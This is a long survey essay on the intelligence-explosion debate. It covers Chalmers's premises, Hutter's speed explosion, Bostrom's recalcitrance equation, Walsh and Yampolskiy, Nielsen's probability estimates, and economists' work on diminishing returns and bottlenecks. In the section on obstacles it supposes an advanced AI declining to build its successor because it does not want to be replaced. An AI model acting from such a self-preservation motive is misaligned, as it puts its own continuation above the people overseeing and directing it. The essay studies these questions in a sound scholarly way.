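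The database was Cyc, whose developers had spent more than two decades entering common-sense facts by hand. Language models instead learned from enormous amounts of text and soon surpassed Cyc.

Yudkowsky had expected each AI to store its knowledge in a form that other AIs couldn't use. Most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement in one laboratory can often help another. Readers of the scorecard disputed that Hanson had won this point, because companies still train most new models from scratch. Companies have been able to use each other's methods more easily than the contents of each other's trained models.

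Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about hardware. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. Progress since 2012 has depended on vastly more computing power than either had. His defenders point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and that some models fit on a laptop. But those models are much weaker than the best ones, and no laptop could have trained them.

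Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw the AI systems that companies later built. Yudkowsky dismissed large, simple neural networks, and Hanson expected AI to need many separate pieces of hand-built knowledge. A reader who commented on *Hard Takeoff* in 2008 came closer, predicting a fairly small program whose "mind" would be a huge collection of learned numbers. The reader concluded that such an AI would gain little by rewriting its own code.

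The evidence from 2026 bears on the last row but doesn't settle it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop at Anthropic was too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Yudkowsky had said that a loop would either fizzle out or explode, and this one has done neither so far. But people still choose the research goals, and he expected the real jump only when an AI could do the theoretical work of AI research.

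Hanson's position also depends on innovations spreading quickly relative to growth. In a later discussion of runaway AI projects on Overcoming Bias, he observed that such scenarios seem to assume a project that keeps its innovations to itself while everyone else's tools barely improve. But leaks between rivals take months, so if a company's doubling time fell to weeks, its competitors could be several doublings behind by the time they had copied anything.

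## Philosophers test the argument, 2010 to 2017

Until 2010 the debate took place mostly on websites and at workshops, and academic philosophers largely ignored it. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought this was a mistake. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

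He distinguished three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has four lines, and he attached the condition "absent defeaters" (roughly, "if nothing intervenes") to each of them:

1. People will build human-level AI before long.
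2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose long periods to make the premises hard to dismiss. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

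The conclusion is about how intelligent machines will become and leaves open how fast that will happen. The argument would succeed even if AI++ took sixty years to develop from human-level AI. Whether years of progress had ever happened in months would be a separate question.

### Can machines match people?

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who know what they want should be able to produce it much faster.

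The evolution of intelligence on Earth is little evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how it evolved lives on such a planet. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this weakness in the evolutionary argument in one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. They also pointed to animals such as octopuses, which evolved some intelligence separately from humans. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) decided to rely mainly on the simulation argument.

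AI companies have since come closest to human-level AI through machine learning, a route Chalmers had also listed, without simulating a brain. Their progress has weakened several objections to premise 1. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, had argued that human-level AI was far off and that surpassing people would require a complete theory of human psychology. AI systems now outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, and no such theory exists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that human thought doesn't consist of following explicit rules, but neural networks don't work that way either. Other critics thought intelligence depended on culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could supply it, and language models have learned a great deal of it from text.

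The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians must be more than rule-following machines. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Whatever the theorem implies about minds in principle, AI systems have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

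Two objections remain. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person without understanding or experiencing anything. No amount of ability can refute this, but it does not affect Chalmers's conclusion because he measured intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that only appeared to understand physics would change the world as much as one that did understand it. The second objection is that current systems do best where results are easy to check, and much worse at open-ended work such as choosing research goals. Whether premise 1 is already true therefore depends on which abilities an average person's intelligence includes.

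### The proportionality thesis

For premise 2, Chalmers argued that people would probably create human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it more carefully does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since even a perfect simulation would only match the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Companies have since repeatedly produced better models by doing both, which supports the premise.

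Premise 3 describes the explosion. Let AI₀ be the people who build the first AI+, let AI₁ be that machine, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, and each later machine can do the same, intelligence passes any level after enough generations. Good left out this step. Chalmers supported it by assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis.

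The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10% better than the last, reaching AI++ takes 49 generations, and the thesis could fail at the fiftieth without affecting the conclusion. It also needs to hold for only one kind of machine. The thesis contains no timescale, so Chalmers added the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than brains do.

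Many people doubt that intelligence is one thing with a scale, so Chalmers restated the argument without it. Let G be some ability, such as programming. G(x) is how much of it a system x has, and G′(x) is the most that any system built by x could have. He needed two conditions:

G′(people) > G(people)

G′ rises at least in proportion to G among the machines that follow

If each machine builds the best successor it can, then after *n* generations:

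G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(people)

An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it. Chalmers therefore added an ability H that people care about, such as doing science, and assumed that a large enough rise in G would produce any given rise in H. The two need not rise at the same rate. If a 100-fold improvement in science took a 1,000-fold improvement in programming, the improvement in science would arrive after 73 generations instead of 49.

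His evidence for the proportionality thesis was that small differences in design ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because Turing was working at the beginning of a field, when one good idea could have a large effect, and he relied on generations of earlier mathematicians. The example also compares people who differ in many ways besides intelligence.

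A teacher in one of his audiences proposed a good test of the argument. A superteacher would be somebody trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and every new teacher starts with an ordinary human brain. AI differs on the second point because designers can change the machine itself, but that doesn't show that the gains would be proportionate.

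Chalmers expected his critics to attack the thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries concentrated on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, since each machine had to be better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This is correct but doesn't help much, because it leaves open whether anybody could build such a series of machines. In *Introduction*, an overview of the commentaries, Awret (2012) describes Aleksander as arguing that rising intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. The philosopher David Thorstad later made diminishing returns central to his criticism of both Chalmers and Bostrom.

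### What could get in the way

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles would keep the loop from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might fall just short of being able to build anything better than themselves, or each improvement might be smaller than the last. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious obstacle. He considered a ceiling near the human level unlikely, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently come close to the limit. He also discussed the risk of improvement stopping at a local peak, where every small change makes a system worse. Unlike evolution, a designer could get past some peaks by spotting a better design elsewhere and building it directly.

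Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to abilities that hardly matter. Machines might become vastly better programmers without getting better at science or at making peace. Chalmers thought this obstacle could be partly overcome, because a machine that was bad at biology might still be excellent at building machines that were good at it.

Manifestation obstacles would stop people or machines from using abilities they have. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature end because something runs out. Others come from motives, such as a ban, or an AI+ that declines to build its successor because it does not want to be replaced. He thought motives were the most likely reason a singularity would not happen. When he raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government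 would not block such research, since another country might then succeed first.

This last group explains the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He deliberately avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion true whatever happened. A ceiling on intelligence is therefore not a defeater, but it would make one of the premises false.

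The conclusion is that AI++ will arrive if nothing prevents it, so even certainty about the premises would not make AI++ inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that the premises are 70% likely to be true and that each century brings a 20% chance of a permanent defeater. If AI++ needs one century, the chance of getting it is 56%. If it needs three, the chance falls to 36%. Chalmers's long deadlines make his premises more likely to be true, but they also leave more time for a defeater to occur. A war or ban that only delayed research would matter much less.

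In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that something would predictably prevent a singularity. He claimed that Chalmers's reasoning would prove too much, because it would imply that a singularity had already happened. Chalmers took him to be relying on Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilizations usually reach superintelligence, and superintelligent beings run many simulations of people, then simulated people far outnumber real ones, and people on Earth are probably simulated. Their creators would have a motive to switch the simulation off before anyone inside it became intelligent enough to threaten them. On this reasoning, the more likely singularities are in general, the less likely one is here.

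Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might start millions of them, leave them running overnight and look only at the statistics at the end. A simulation that nobody watched would pose little danger, so nobody would need to stop it. Both men were guessing how beings they could know almost nothing about would behave, and Prinz's conclusion follows only if his guess is right about most simulators. Prinz's objection also doesn't dispute the three premises, only how likely a defeater is. He added that people might destroy themselves in more ordinary ways, and Chalmers was content to let his limited conclusion stand.

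By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries fully endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of those seven dealt with his argument in detail.

### What would explode, and who would notice

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter gave one of the four endorsements and questioned what the word "explosion" referred to. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguished a speed explosion, an enormous increase in computing power, from an intelligence explosion, and argued that the first could happen without the second.

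Hutter imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power sped up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants would notice only that events outside seemed to slow down. If it was used to add inhabitants, each would be no cleverer than before, though together they might invent more. The minds would have longer to think about each thing they saw, and so probably make better decisions, only if they ran faster than their surroundings. Hutter also thought a software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve but computing power stays fixed, was implausible, though he gave little argument for this.

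In what Hutter called an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. People outside could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until the activity looked to them like noise. In an outward explosion, computers spread through more and more matter, and outsiders would have to compete with them for resources or flee. Hutter concluded that there might be an intelligence explosion that neither insiders nor outsiders could recognise.

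Chalmers was more inclined to think both would notice. An inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and the software minds could compare themselves with slower processes. He also thought speed alone could produce something close to a singularity. A being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in years would be far beyond any person, even if each of its thoughts were ordinary. If a singularity means years of advances arriving in months, observers would only need to see the results. If a software society did a century of medical research in a year, they could see the advance from the cures it published, even if nobody could follow the work.

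How much of the universe a civilization uses depends largely on the direction of the explosion. An inward explosion could end on one planet, once the computers are as efficient as physics allows, while an outward one ends only when the accessible matter runs out. Hutter observed that expansion usually takes the easiest path and that expanding into space takes a lot of resources, so a singularity might be entirely inward.

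He also asked whether intelligence could grow without limit. He and Shane Legg had proposed a measure that scores an agent between 0 and 1 according to how well it achieves goals, averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. Intelligence on this measure therefore has an upper limit, but an intelligence explosion might still take machines far beyond people if people score near the bottom.

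Chess shows why the choice of scale matters. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and the best program at time *t* scores *t*, for any *t* below 1. Progress on this scale is steady and stops at perfection. If the same programs are instead scored by 1/(1 − *t*), the score is 10 when *t* is 0.9, 100 when *t* is 0.99, and grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. Hutter thought the first scale more sensible, because a program near perfection isn't infinitely better than one slightly below it. He doubted that people were near the top of the wider scale but could not rule it out.

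### Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers's thesis says how much better each machine is but not how long the improvement takes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dealt with time directly. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. The equation is close to a definition, and its predictions depend entirely on how the two quantities change as the system improves.

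In the simplest loop, the system does all the work itself and its optimization power equals its intelligence. In the table, intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, and the unit of time is how long the system would take to double its intelligence if it kept improving at its starting speed.

| Time | Recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises |
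|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |

The three columns match the three cases in the first section's table of doubling times. In the right-hand column, recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, and intelligence becomes infinite at time 1.

Bostrom used a curve of this explosive kind, which became infinite after 18 months. He offered his equations only as illustrations, according to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book. He expected recalcitrance to rise as a system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), and considered a moderate or fast one likely.

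One criticism in *Superintelligence 6* is that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff was weak. Part of it relied on overhangs, meaning resources a new AI could exploit at once, such as idle computers or a vast store of text. Each overhang can be used only once, and AI developers had probably used up much of both already. The rest of the case depends on growth in optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system. That growth would have to come first from people becoming interested in the project and then from the system improving itself. The criticism has held up fairly well. Developers now train their models on much of the available text, so a later system could not gain much by reading it. But human effort has grown enormously, as Bostrom expected.

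### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he did not expect runaway growth in their intelligence. He gave six arguments for this view in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made nearly the same arguments in 2015. He reconsidered them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) and concluded that a singularity was more likely than Walsh thought.

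Walsh first argued, using Vinge's example of a dog, that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, so faster computers won't necessarily produce more intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that nobody had tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that some people with most of their brain missing live nearly normal lives. This is speculation, but Yampolskiy argued that Walsh's claim is too, until somebody can run the experiment on a simulated dog. A better answer is that the loop starts with machines that can already do research, and extra computing power can also go into training a larger model, which makes it more capable as well as faster. Walsh noted that recent progress had come largely from larger networks and more data.

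Walsh next denied that human intelligence is a tipping point. He argued that Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and that human-level intelligence may not be enough to start a runaway process. Yampolskiy answered with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything that any computer can. This does make people special, but an old home computer with unlimited memory would be special in the same way, and it can't design anything. Yampolskiy had given a better reason for doubt in his earlier paper. People have access to their own "source code" in DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Walsh is right that the human level isn't inherently a tipping point. But the argument only needs some level of skill at AI research above which self-improvement sustains itself, and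 we don't know whether that level is within reach.

The third objection, which Walsh called one of the strongest and Yampolskiy probably the strongest, concerns meta-intelligence: being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Walsh wrote that deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself, which people had done with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. Yampolskiy replied that a machine better than people at everything would by definition be better at AI research, so it would find any improvements there were, though he conceded that nobody knew whether there were any. Walsh's claim about deep learning is out of date now that AI models help to build their successors, but his distinction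 still matters because people still choose the research goals.

Walsh's fourth argument was diminishing returns, either because the easy improvements come first or because the subject gets harder. He quoted Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who called the growing difficulty of understanding the mind a "complexity brake". Yampolskiy pointed out that gains can shrink for ever and still add up to infinity, as in this series:

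1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

He is right, but the series grows too slowly to produce a singularity. If the first machine had a level of 1 and its successors added 1/2, 1/3 and so on, reaching ten times the starting level would take more than 12,000 generations, or almost 34 years at one generation a day. Reaching 100 times the starting level would take more than 10⁴³ days. The series shows only that diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling. He also suggested that a better machine might make more valuable discoveries, which would cancel the diminishing returns, but this assumes what is in dispute, though it is possible.

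The fifth argument was that intelligence might have limits. Some would come from physics, and others might emerge from complexity, like the apparent limit of a few hundred stable relationships per person. Walsh saw no reason to think such limits were near the human level, and little reason to think they were far above it. Yampolskiy thought they might be too distant to matter. He and Chalmers are more convincing here. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, and a data centre doesn't, so it would be surprising if both had about the same limits.

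Walsh's final argument came from the theory of computation. Some problems can't be solved by any computer, and others become harder so quickly that even exponential progress barely helps. If each further step of a problem doubles the work, a thousand times more computing power allows only about ten more steps. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligent machine needn't solve impossible problems, as there are plenty of possible ones at every level of difficulty. He also hoped that quantum computers or other new machines would avoid the limits. But quantum computers can't solve the impossible problems either, and nobody has shown that they can quickly solve the hardest practical ones. These limits matter for a singularity if improving AI is itself one of the problems that resist extra computing power. If it were entirely so, the extra computing power of the past decade should have improved AI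 very little. It improved AI a great deal, though returns could still fall.

None of the six arguments rules out a singularity. Of these, only diminishing returns and meta-intelligence could still prevent one, and both are reasons to doubt the proportionality thesis.

### Multiplying the doubts

In 2011 the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen tried to work out what all this uncertainty implies. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, defined three events:

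- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, then:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend, given that nobody understood intelligence well and that people are usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought that putting the probability of A at either 1% or 99% would require a deep insight into the brain that nobody had.

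| | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sceptic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate sceptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Extreme enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

The extreme enthusiast's estimate is about 365 times the extreme sceptic's, although they differ by at most a factor of nine on any one step. Even the two moderates' estimates differ by a factor of more than 40. Nielsen concluded that a few per cent was about the lowest estimate a person without extreme views could give, which is high for an event that many people had dismissed as science fiction.

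Readers found weaknesses in the method. One worried that it would give respectable odds to anything people know little about. Another argued that the answer depends on how many steps a person chooses to count. Nielsen replied, correctly, that splitting a step in two changes nothing if the probabilities are right. But people who assign a cautious range to each step will get a different answer. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the extreme sceptic's answer from 0.2% to 0.04%.

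Another reader objected that the world might be transformed without B. Software as intelligent as a person would be easy to copy and run at high speed, as Hanson had argued, and this might be enough to transform the world even if the software never became more intelligent. If the moderate sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of a transformation when A happens and B does not, this adds a term of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.6%, to the equation, which more than doubles the total to 2.8%.

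Much of the doubt about A has gone since Nielsen wrote. Raising p(A) to 0.95 for everybody lifts the extreme sceptic's answer almost tenfold, from 0.2% to 1.9%, but the extreme enthusiast's only from 73% to 77%. Their answers still differ by a factor of about 40, mostly because they disagree about B, the claim that machines could keep improving themselves faster than the work gets harder.

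## Economists and philosophers on diminishing returns, 1995 to 2024

Economists were measuring how fast research gets harder long before most philosophers took an interest in machines that might do research. In early economic models of growth through research, doubling the number of researchers would double the economy's growth rate. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this, because they had employed more and more researchers without growing any faster.

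Jones changed one assumption. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, and *S* the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, his equation is:

dA/dt = S × Aᵠ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers raises *A* by the same percentage every year, as in the older models. If φ is 0, they add the same amount to *A* every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage. If φ is negative, the amount they add also shrinks, because they have already found the easy ideas.

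Whenever φ is below 1, steady percentage growth takes ever more researchers. In the long run:

growth rate of A = growth rate of S / (1 − φ)

If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, *A* also grows by 2% a year when φ is 0, but by only 1% when φ is −1. Researchers are people, so long-run growth depends on population growth. Population size matters because, as Jones (1998) explained in *Growth*, ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. A larger population finds more ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

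The researchers in the equation need not be people. If they are programs, and each doubling of *A* lets companies run twice as many of them, the equation gives a very different result.

| φ | Research needed for each doubling of *A*, compared with the last | Time it takes a fixed number of researchers | Time it takes if researchers double along with *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | The same | Half as long |
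| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 1.4 times as long | 0.7 times as long |
| 0 | Twice as much | Twice as long | The same |
| −1 | Four times as much | Four times as long | Twice as long |

In the last column, growth accelerates whenever φ is above 0. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, *r* equals 1/(1 − φ), so this is the same as *r* being above 1. Automated research can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, meaning that each doubling takes more work than the last.

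### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on how fast ideas get harder to find. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. If growth stays steady while the effective number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

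They applied this measure to a range of industries, products and firms, and everywhere they looked, ideas were getting harder to find. Their clearest example was Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end of that period, keeping up the pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort had to double about once a decade.

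Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites figures that show a similar pattern in medicine and farming. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

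Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold over that time, each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before, which could still allow a runaway loop. If the researchers had been programs whose number doubled with each doubling of density, each doubling would have taken about 57% as long as the last. Solomonoff's series would then reach infinity after about 4.7 years, compared with four years if difficulty never rose.

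That calculation greatly overstates the strength of the feedback loop. When the number of researchers doubles, they duplicate some of one another's work, and a new generation of chips needs a new factory however many researchers design it. Improving chips could also get harder more quickly near a physical limit than it did in the previous forty years. But the Moore's law data don't show that returns to research were too weak for an explosion. If anything, they show that returns in this one field were strong and that the number of researchers grew slowly.

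### The slowest task

The missing factory in that example is a bottleneck. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made bottlenecks central to their account of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that has lasted at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips.

"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, takes its main idea from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more food per worker than they used to, and food has become cheap, so agriculture now makes up a small part of national income. Services that are hard to make more efficient make up a growing part. In the long run, growth depends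 on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose that a research project consists of ten steps, each of which takes ten hours, and machines can speed up nine of them.

| How much faster machines make the nine steps | Hours for the nine steps | Hours for the tenth step | How much faster the project is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
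| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 9.9 |

If machines do nine of a project's ten equally long steps and people do the tenth at the old pace, making the machines ten times as fast makes the project more than five times as fast. A second tenfold improvement makes the project less than twice as fast again, and a third adds about 8%. No improvement in the machines can make the project more than ten times as fast as it was at the start.

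If machines took over half of the tenth step, the limit would rise from 10 to 20. Aghion and his co-authors studied what happens if machines take over a fixed share of the remaining human tasks every year, so that the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The effective amount of research then grows exponentially even if the number of researchers doesn't. If the human part halved every year and φ were 0, *A* would double every year, but the doubling time would never get shorter.

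Growth follows a different pattern only when machines can do every task. The stock of machines then replaces the number of researchers in the equation, and a richer economy can build more machines. Aghion and colleagues showed that *A* then becomes infinite in a finite time if φ is above 0. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* concludes that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them.

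These results assume that one kind of task is a poor substitute for another, as when no amount of computer simulation can replace a clinical trial. If tasks substitute for each other more easily, infinite growth is possible without full automation. In one of their examples, automating half of the tasks in both production and research is enough. (One step of their published proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell has since supplied a correct one.) If substitution were easier still, growth in the model would explode without any automation, because adding equipment would make up for a shortage of researchers. No such explosion has happened, which is a good reason to think that research tasks mostly depend on one another.

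Even full automation might not be enough to produce a singularity. One possible obstacle is the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, researchers spend longer learning what others have discovered, though an AI that could absorb far more than any person might escape this problem. Another obstacle is that people may already have found the best and easiest ideas, and a more capable researcher would not replenish the supply.

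The laws of nature may also limit progress on some essential task. Computers became about a hundred billion times as fast between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into useful work. Economic growth didn't accelerate over that period. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), makes the same point about desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects weak links, the essential tasks that are hard to improve, to slow the acceleration.

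Inventing might also stop being profitable. If each invention became obsolete almost as soon as somebody made it, inventors would earn nothing. In one of Aghion's models, they then stop working and growth tapers off. But this model requires people to do part of the inventing, so we can learn little from it about a world in which machines do all of it. The chapter also contains a hopeful conjecture that if imitation became automatic, researchers would put their effort into entirely new kinds of product, and ideas might even become easier to find.

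### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad, a philosopher, applied much of this economics to the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom. He disputed the claim that self-improving machines, once they reach human-level general intelligence, will keep accelerating until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is stronger than the claim that years of progress will arrive in months, which is also called a singularity. By his reckoning, even intelligence that doubled every two years would usually grow too slowly to fit the stronger claim, because a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He was willing to grant that AI might reach human-level general intelligence, and he didn't argue that a singularity is physically impossible.

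He began with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he meant improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Somebody who started by giving the hypothesis a 1% chance would need evidence 99 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false to reach 50%, and a few suggestive considerations are not that strong.

The starting probability one should give a singularity depends a great deal on how one describes it. The claim that growth will stay hyperbolic while intelligence increases a thousandfold deserves a low one. A less extraordinary claim is that machines will come to do most AI research and that their numbers will grow faster than the work gets harder, which could be enough to produce years of progress in months. The past jumps between Hanson's growth modes also make the claim less extraordinary. Thorstad is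 right that defenders have to supply the evidence, but much of what they need concerns fairly ordinary questions about research.

His second reason is that ideas get harder to find. He argued that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so automation can't remove it. He saw "a sliver of truth" in the objection that AI researchers are different, since machines are better than people at holding large amounts of knowledge. In a footnote, he limited his claim to what a fixed amount of research produces, leaving aside how much research machines could supply.

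The best reply is based on the amount they could supply. The number of human researchers grows at the pace of populations and budgets, but if software does the research, the number of researchers grows with technological progress. Thorstad correctly warned that even a small rate of diminishing returns has a very large effect when it compounds over many cycles. In the chip industry, the research needed to double density rose 14% with each doubling, which compounded into a factor of 18. But a workforce that doubled with every doubling of density would have grown about three million times over the same period, far faster than the research needed. Jones himself, in a summary on his list of *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, includes the prospect that AI might augment or replace human researchers among the forces working against a slowdown in growth.

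Thorstad's third reason, bottlenecks, relies on the arithmetic of the ten steps. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. He suspected that some software might already be close to the best possible, because people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. Better hardware requires mines, factories, machine tools and electricity, and it isn't plausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

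The argument that slow steps limit a self-improvement loop is strong against a thousandfold acceleration but much weaker against a tenfold one, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A singularity would be ruled out if half of the work couldn't be sped up, but a hundredfold acceleration would still be possible if only a hundredth couldn't. A software-only loop also avoids mines and factories, although it still needs chips for experiments.

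The fourth reason is that chipmaking faces physical and financial limits. Circuits packed with more transistors need more energy and can overheat. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad reported that most experts thought Moore's law had already ended or would end in the 2020s.

Limits of this kind will certainly stop growth eventually, but they are little help in predicting how far it will go first. Computing power can also keep growing after Moore's law ends, because companies can still buy more chips, design chips specially for AI and improve their algorithms. AI companies have done all three on a large scale. The financial limit matters more in the near future, since no company can multiply its spending tenfold very many times. It applies less to software improvements, which let a company get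 more research from the chips it already has.

Thorstad's last and most important reason is the weak link between hardware and ability. He cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

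Part of this result depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score ten times the weaker player's, and an 800-point lead makes it a hundred times. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Hutter's two scales for chess programs illustrated the same problem. Thorstad anticipated complaints about his measures and reasonably invited his opponents to supply better ones.

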